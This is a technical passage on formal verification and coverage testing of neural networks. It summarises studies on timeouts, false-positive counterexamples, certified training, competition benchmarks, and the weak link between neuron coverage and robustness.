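Cutting up the inputs becomes expensive even sooner. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the number of boxes of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to tile a space with $d$ inputs is:

$$N=\Big(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big)^d$$

| Inputs | Example | Boxes with $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Pieces after halving each input once |
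|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A square | 100 | 4 |
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 100,000 | 32 |
| 30 | Sentence vectors | $10^{30}$ | $10^9$ |
| 784 | MNIST | $10^{784}$ | $10^{236}$ |

At a million boxes per second, checking the sentence vectors would take about $3\times10^{16}$ years. A verifier can use larger boxes where the proof is easy, so it may need far fewer. But with 784 inputs, halving the range of each one would already produce $2^{784}$ boxes, too many to check.

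Proofs for a whole input space are therefore most practical when there are few inputs. In cersyve, a competition benchmark, the task is to determine whether safety conditions for a control system hold in every state within fixed limits. The states have two to six dimensions, and three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

### Four reasons why a proof fails

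A low verification rate can have several causes, and a better verifier helps with only some of them:

- **A real counterexample.** The network gives different labels within the region, so no proof exists.
- **A loose abstraction.** The network is robust, but the shape contains extra points that prevent the proof.
- **A timeout.** The verifier stops before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.
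- **An ambiguous image.** The label changes, but a person would accept the new label too.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | $\varepsilon$ | Cases | Verified | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 993 | 294 | 695 | 4 |
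| 2 | 0.05 | 993 | 96 | 881 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 926 | 518 | 340 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 926 | 160 | 584 | 182 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 840 | 402 | 313 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 840 | 102 | 507 | 231 |

For the four-layer network, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.05 cut the number of proofs by 358. Counterexamples rose by 244 and timeouts by 114, so counterexamples account for about two thirds of the drop. Even if the network were robust on all 182 balls that timed out, a perfect verifier would raise the verification rate only from 17% to 37%, because the other 63% of balls contain counterexamples.

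At $\varepsilon=0.03$, timeouts rose from 0.4% of cases for two-layer networks to 7% for four-layer networks and 15% for six-layer networks. The deeper networks also have more neurons, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

The table has no column for loose abstractions because α,β-CROWN splits the problem when its bounds are too loose, and times out if splitting doesn't tighten them soon enough. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example that shows the effect of a loose abstraction. A small convolutional MNIST network classified 88 of 100 images correctly. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a complete verifier proved 69 of the 88 balls robust and found the other 19 not robust. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes without splitting, can prove only 56. Of its 32 failures, 13 are therefore due to the loose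 abstraction and 19 to real counterexamples.

For three CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon=0.03$, Afzal and colleagues' figures show 37 proofs, 2,231 counterexamples and 136 timeouts. More computing time would make little difference for these networks, because only the timeouts are undecided.

### Counterexamples with a defensible label

In one counterexample from Afzal and colleagues, a small change to a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6 makes the network label it 6. This violates local robustness, but a person might accept either answer. They call such a case a false positive.

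Thousands of images were too many to inspect by hand, so acceptable labels were determined from other classifiers' predictions. A label was acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers predicted it for MNIST, or at least four of 13 for CIFAR-10. If no label reached the threshold, the threshold was lowered. A counterexample was a false positive if the network's new label was acceptable for the altered image.

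Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first network for each dataset, with $\varepsilon=0.03$. Pooling all their counts gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

They then checked the judges' decisions for those first networks by eye. Of the 48 MNIST counterexamples that the judges had excused, 13 were real mistakes. Of the 647 that the judges had counted as mistakes, 44 had a defensible label. Adding these 44 to the 35 that were correctly excused gives 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The judges had missed more than half of these false positives. For CIFAR-10, the corrected count is 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

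A ball that contains a defensible counterexample can also contain a clearer mistake. Afzal and colleagues repeated the search but allowed the network to give any label that the judges accepted for the original image. For the two-layer MNIST network, the number of balls with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and people judged 22 of the new counterexamples to be false positives. Most balls with an ambiguous counterexample therefore also contained a clearer mistake. Ambiguity probably accounts for about 5% of this network's failures, well below the 11.4% figure.

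### Verifying several balls together

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduce the running time by sharing work between similar images. Their tool, BaVerLy, has four steps:

1. Group images that have the same label and activate nearly the same neurons.
2. Analyse each ball separately up to an intermediate layer.
3. From that layer on, try to prove the whole group with one exact optimisation problem.
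4. If the proof fails, use the solver's answer to identify a suspect ball. Check that ball alone and continue with the others.

BaVerLy starts the joint proof at an intermediate layer because images of the same class tend to become more alike as they pass through the network. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen instead drew a single box around each group of input images, they proved at most two of the 98 balls in ten hours. BaVerLy settled all 98 in 1.36 hours.

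On networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one. The largest gain was on 100 images of the digit 1 and a network with 500 ReLUs, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. Both results come from runs with MIPVerify, the exact verifier BaVerLy builds on, so it is unclear how much grouping would help faster tools that run on graphics processors.

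A constant speed-up also can't keep pace with exponential growth. If each extra unstable neuron doubled the work, a verifier 4.1 times as fast could handle only two more of them in the same time.

### Tighter bounds from the counterexample side

A verifier can close in on the smallest lead of the correct label from both sides. An abstraction gives a lower bound, and the lead at any real input in the region is an upper bound. *E-Globe* describes a tool that improves the upper bound. For each unstable ReLU with input $z$, it adds two numbers, $p$ and $q$:

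$$z=p-q,\qquad \text{ReLU}(z)=p,\qquad p\ge0,\quad q\ge0,\quad pq=0$$

The last condition forces at least one of the two numbers to be zero, so $p$ is exactly the ReLU's output. Every solution therefore describes a real run of the network, and a solution with a negative lead is a real counterexample.

On 100 CIFAR-10 cases, an exact solver's running time grew almost exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. The new method found an upper bound in 30 seconds or less when fewer than about 180 neurons were unstable. Its bounds were also much closer to the true minimum than those from a gradient-based attack.

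But a tight upper bound can't prove robustness. Proofs depend on the lower bounds, which come from the same kind of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses. The tool chooses the next split using the neuron states at the worst input it has found, which made the lower bound rise faster in the one difficult case tested. It can also stop once the two bounds are close enough. The reported speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times over the exact solver depend on this tolerance, and if zero lies between the bounds when the tool stops, robustness is neither proved nor disproved.

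### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also change the network instead of the verifier. In certified training, they use abstract interpretation to bound the worst loss in the ball around each training image, then adjust the network to reduce that bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the best current methods use boxes, even though boxes give loose bounds. This is plausibly because training favours networks for which boxes are accurate enough.

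One leading method, MTL-IBP, combines two losses:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{ver}}$, computed from the boxes, can overestimate the worst loss in the ball, while $L_{\text{adv}}$, computed from an attack, can underestimate it. The weight $\alpha$ helps set the balance between provable robustness and ordinary accuracy.

The competition included networks trained this way. The table shows results for those with the standard width, on 10,000 test images each. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

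| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Training for balls four times as wide lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points. But there were fewer timeouts, so wider balls don't always take longer to verify if the network is trained for them.

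Verification remains slow even for these networks. Across these networks and three wider versions, α,β-CROWN reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 images, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 60 mostly difficult images from these networks, where the time limit averaged six minutes per image and the best tool settled 38.

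Most papers report a single setting for each training method, which makes it hard to compare a method tuned for accuracy with one tuned for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's best trade-offs between the two. They often beat the published results through better tuning alone, and found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially for larger balls.

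Research on certified training also still uses fairly small networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), one network guides the training of another, and both have seven layers, in line with other recent work.

### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

The results for α,β-CROWN, the winner, show how loosely size and difficulty are related.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled | Of which proofs |
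|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Image generators joined to networks that check the image | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 8 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 139 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
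| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Some of its 18 regions let only one pixel change. Others let every pixel change, but they can still be tiny if each pixel may change only slightly. The generators and lattice networks have many parameters but very few inputs, and most of the lattice networks' weights are zero.

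The vision transformers are far smaller but harder to verify, because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the benchmark leaves out most images with known adversarial examples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples elsewhere. No tool proved any instance for the binarised networks, which restrict weights or neuron outputs to +1 and −1.

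The percentages for TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 are not certified accuracies, because the benchmarks leave out images that a simple method can already verify.

Tools now solve older problems much faster. Some of the original ACAS Xu queries took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

### What a partly verified input space means

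When a verifier times out on a ball, it usually reports only "unknown", even if it has already proved the label for most of the ball's pieces. Some fairness tools report partial results instead. These tools check whether changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, would change the network's decision.

*Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021) presents one such tool, Libra. It runs a sound forward analysis, then works backwards with exact polyhedra. Where it can't guarantee fairness, it describes the biased regions of the input space and measures their size. *FairQuant* (2024) presents another tool, which repeatedly refines its analysis and calculates the percentage of individuals whose decisions are provably fair.

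Suppose such an analysis runs out of time after proving fairness on 80% of the input space and finding bias on 5%. The network is then fair on between 80% and 95% of the space. The proof for each finished piece is complete, so a later run can continue with the remaining 15%.

These percentages measure volume coverage, so they don't show how many real people have a guarantee. Most applicants could fall in the unproved 15%.

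A high percentage is even less informative about attacks. In a full ball around an MNIST image, the part in which all 784 pixels move in the harmful direction fills only $2^{-784}$ of the volume, or about $10^{-236}$. A verifier could therefore prove the label for almost the whole ball and still leave out the corner an attacker would use.

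## Does a test set that exercises more neurons give more assurance?

When a verifier runs out of time, engineers have to rely on tests and need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. For ordinary programs, they often measure statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test runs. Low coverage is a clear warning because an untested statement could contain any error, but high coverage is weaker evidence because a statement can work for one input and fail for another.

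Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single input runs nearly all of it. Inputs differ in the values they produce at the neurons, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input in the test set $T$ switches on:

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\#\{k:\; z_k(x)>0\text{ for some }x\in T\}}{\#\{\text{neurons}\}}$$

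This is the simplest kind of structural test coverage. Unlike test-set coverage, the share of held-out points inside verified regions, it involves no proof.

### Three inputs that switch on every neuron

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a small network with two inputs and two layers of three ReLU neurons:

$$a_1=\text{ReLU}(4x_1+x_2),\quad a_2=\text{ReLU}(-2x_2),\quad a_3=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

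$$b_1=\text{ReLU}(2a_1-7a_2+a_3),\quad b_2=\text{ReLU}(3a_1+6a_2-5a_3),\quad b_3=\text{ReLU}(-a_1+4a_2+9a_3)$$

| Input | Neurons switched on | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | $a_1, b_1, b_2$ | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| (0, −1) | $a_2, b_2, b_3$ | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| (0, 1) | $a_1, a_3, b_1, b_3$ | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1) alone would have been enough. Larger networks are often just as easy to cover. If a neuron is on for a tenth of all inputs, the chance that none of 100 random inputs switches it on is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) used 800 images of a single digit to switch on every neuron of an MNIST network.

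Covering every combination of neuron states is much harder. In the six-neuron network, 12 on/off combinations occur over regions with nonzero area, and the three inputs reach only three of them. The smallest MNIST network that Sun, Huang and colleagues tested has 152 hidden neurons, so it has up to $2^{152}$ combinations, or about $6\times10^{45}$. Even one test for each combination would not prove robustness, because two inputs that produce the same combination can still get different labels.

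### Finer criteria

Later criteria are harder to meet than one that only requires the tests to activate each neuron. Usman and colleagues measured how fully the 10,000 MNIST test images met each criterion on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The table shows their results.

| Criterion | What the tests have to do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Switch each neuron on | 96.12% |
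| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Push each neuron's value above 0.75 | 67.05% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | Reach every tenth of each neuron's range in training | 90.7% |
| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | Reach every thousandth of that range | 59.10% |
| Boundary coverage | Go above and below that range | 0.58% |
| Sign–sign coverage | Show that each neuron can switch each neuron in the next layer | 10.62% |

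Coverage of the same network by the same images ranges from 0.58% to 96.12% depending on the criterion, so a coverage figure means little unless the criterion is stated. Boundary coverage is low because the test images closely resemble the training images, which means that a test set that represents the data well scores poorly on this criterion.

Sign–sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure that aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. Suppose a program acts if ($a>3$ or $b=0$) and $c\ne4$. With $b=1$ and $c=5$, raising $a$ from 3 to 4 changes the decision, so those two tests cover the condition on $a$.

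For networks, Sun, Huang and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if changing from one input to the other switches both neurons and no other neuron in the earlier layer. In the six-neuron network, moving from (0, −1) to (0.1, −0.01) switches $a_1$ on and leaves $a_2$ on and $a_3$ off. It also switches $b_1$ on and $b_3$ off, so these two inputs cover two of the nine pairs, $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_1, b_3)$. Three related criteria accept a large change in a neuron's value in place of one or both switches.

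Although $a_2$ stays on, its value falls from 2 to 0.02, which accounts for most of the change in $b_1$. So the two inputs don't isolate the effect of $a_1$ as cleanly as the two program tests isolate the condition on $a$.

### Coverage is a poor guide to robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks in total. For each network, they measured the coverage achieved by the standard test set and computed a CLEVER score, which estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

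The networks were ranked by neuron coverage and by CLEVER robustness score, and the rankings were compared with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. It was between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage had the better CLEVER score in only 36% to 42% of pairs. Only one of the other criteria correlated positively with the CLEVER scores, and only weakly and on CIFAR-10. Changes in coverage after retraining did not predict gains in robustness either.

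This comparison uses one test set on many networks, whereas a tester usually wants to compare several test sets on one network. It shows that coverage is a poor measure of a network's robustness, but it doesn't show whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

Studies of test generation address that question more directly. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment from *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), in which a method that sought higher coverage was worse than gradient-based attacks at both finding defects and improving robustness. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a reward for coverage to existing attacks and found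 that higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

Earlier successes of coverage-guided testing may have come from the search for adversarial examples rather than from coverage, according to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Sun, Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their method looked for pairs of inputs that were as close together as possible, which is much like searching for adversarial examples. Their generated tests reached 86.7% to 100% sign–sign coverage on ten MNIST networks, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples.

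The most recent evidence, from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), concerns language models. The study started from 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that kept their label or 5,000 adversarial ones that changed it. In models such as Llama-2, the share of neurons pushed above their training maximum rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless texts and 22.6 with the adversarial ones. Across all coverage criteria and models, the average difference between the two kinds of text was only about 0.3 points. Most of the extra coverage therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not they revealed an error.

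### What coverage can still measure

Coverage is better at detecting a lack of variety. Usman and colleagues compared sets of 800 MNIST images that contained between one and ten different digits. The set with all ten digits had the highest coverage under 11 of 14 criteria and settings, while accuracy hardly differed between the sets. Counting labels would reveal missing digits more directly, but coverage also works on unlabelled data.

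Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 44 of the 55 cases in their tables (the paper's text says 56). Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to this kind of experiment because altered copies that look alike to a person can produce very different neuron values. The expected order may therefore not match how much the sets vary inside the network.

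Kim and colleagues also show that a measure can reward variety and still fail as a coverage criterion. NLC, a leading recent criterion, adds up the variances and covariances of neuron values. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still checks everything the smaller one did. NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%.

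Weidi Sun, whose Sliding Door Network has few enough regions to list, defends coverage in a doctoral thesis, *Coverage Testing and Global Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (2023). Sun acknowledges the doubts about whether coverage helps find faults, but argues that it is useful for comparing test sets and choosing extra training data. The thesis reports that coverage criteria work for both, and that Sun's own criterion works best.

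Dong and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict the claim about training data, because the two experiments chose their data differently. Dong and colleagues retrained on whatever their attacks produced and measured coverage afterwards, while Sun used coverage to guide the choice of data. Coverage could help with that choice even if it doesn't predict the benefit of data chosen in another way.

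### Full neuron coverage without a useful proof

A small network shows how far neuron coverage and robustness can diverge. It has one input between 0 and 1 and ten layers, each with two ReLU neurons. Every layer computes:

$$T(y)=2\,\text{ReLU}(y)-4\,\text{ReLU}(y-0.5)$$

As $y$ goes from 0 to 1, $T$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further layer doubles the number of rises and falls, so the final output has 1,024 of them in total. The network gives label A where this output is above 0.5 and label B elsewhere, so the label switches 1,024 times, at points about 0.001 apart.

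A ball with $\varepsilon=0.001$ is about 0.002 wide, so every such ball contains a switch between classes. The network is therefore not robust anywhere at this radius, and no sound verifier can prove any of these balls robust. But the single input $x=2/3$ gives 100% neuron coverage. Since $T(2/3)=2/3$, every layer receives the value 2/3, which is above both 0 and 0.5, so all 20 neurons activate.

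A finer criterion doesn't help here. A thousand random inputs would almost certainly reach every tenth of every neuron's range too.

### A useful proof with 5% neuron coverage

The opposite case needs neurons that ordinary data never switch on. Let one input range from 0 to 10, give label A a constant score of 5, and give label B the score:

$$f_B(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{19}\text{ReLU}\Big(x-9-\frac{i}{20}\Big)$$

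The test set has 90 inputs between 1 and 4, which should get label A, and 10 between 6 and 8, which should get label B. The network classifies all 100 correctly, but these inputs activate only one of its 20 neurons. On the interval from 1 to 4, the box rules give $f_B$ a range of exactly 1 to 4. This range is below 5, so the whole interval provably gets label A. This verified region contains 90% of the test points, although neuron coverage is only 5%.

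The low figure does reflect untested behavior. At $x=10$, all 20 neurons are on and $f_B$ drops to 0.5, so the network returns to label A. If the correct label there is B, a tester who tried to raise neuron coverage would find the mistake. The proof still holds because it covers only the interval from 1 to 4.

Within a single region, higher coverage can suggest that a proof will be harder. If a neuron is on for one test in the region and off for another, it is unstable there. A few tests therefore give a quick lower bound on the number of unstable neurons.

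### Testing many regions at once

Testers can also search for faults in many perturbation balls together. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) presents a tool called MuL2, which uses balls defined by straight-line distance. It samples random points on their surfaces, moves any out-of-range pixel value to the nearest allowed one, and runs the network on the result. Sampling only the surface loses little, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. With 784 pixels and a radius of 4, about 86% of the volume is more than 3.99 from the centre.

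Looking at several balls together reveals requirements that no network can meet. For example, if the balls around a 4 and a 9 overlap, no network can label every point in the first ball 4 and every point in the second 9. MuL2 therefore doesn't count a label change in the overlap as a fault. In tests with large radii, this removed 1.8% to 3.6% of the reported faults for three networks.

MuL2 also records which label the network confuses with which. MNIST has ten classes, so there are 90 possible confusions. In two hours, using 1,000 MNIST images and a radius of 4, MuL2 found 10,798 faults for the small network LeNet-1, covering 56 of the possible confusions, and 554 faults for LeNet-5, covering 16. It also found 1,310 faults for ResNet50, which classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

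Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 with DeepHunter, a tool guided by neuron coverage, on LeNet-5. DeepHunter found most of its kinds of confusion within five minutes and few after that. MuL2 found more kinds than DeepHunter when the tester allowed changes within a radius of 9.5, but fewer at a radius of 9. MuL2 samples at random, so a low fault count is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker.

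### What tests and proofs add to each other

Testing can find counterexamples before engineers run a verifier, so they don't try to prove a false property. Test data also show where new inputs are likely to fall, which helps them decide which regions to verify.

Tests can also check whether a proved label is correct. All 959 MNIST test images in Geng and colleagues' verified region for the digit 1 were labelled 1. If those images played no part in choosing the region, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of future images there will be labelled as another digit. The proof can't provide this figure. Tests on the deployed system can reveal rounding errors that a proof based on exact arithmetic leaves out.

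A proof covers all the points between the tests, and it can show that no test will switch on certain neurons. Usman and colleagues ran 7,386 runway images through a network that estimates an aircraft's position, and about a third of its neurons never switched on. They note that such a neuron may be unnecessary, or the test set may be inadequate. Abstract interpretation can sometimes settle which is true by computing an upper limit on the neuron's value over the whole input range. If that limit is zero or less, no test in the range can switch the neuron on, and engineers can remove it without changing any output.

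Proof methods can also direct the search for new tests. The framework in Sun's thesis searches near a network's decision boundaries for inputs that look like real data rather than noise. Any such inputs show which boundaries an attacker could exploit, including boundaries far from every image in the test set.
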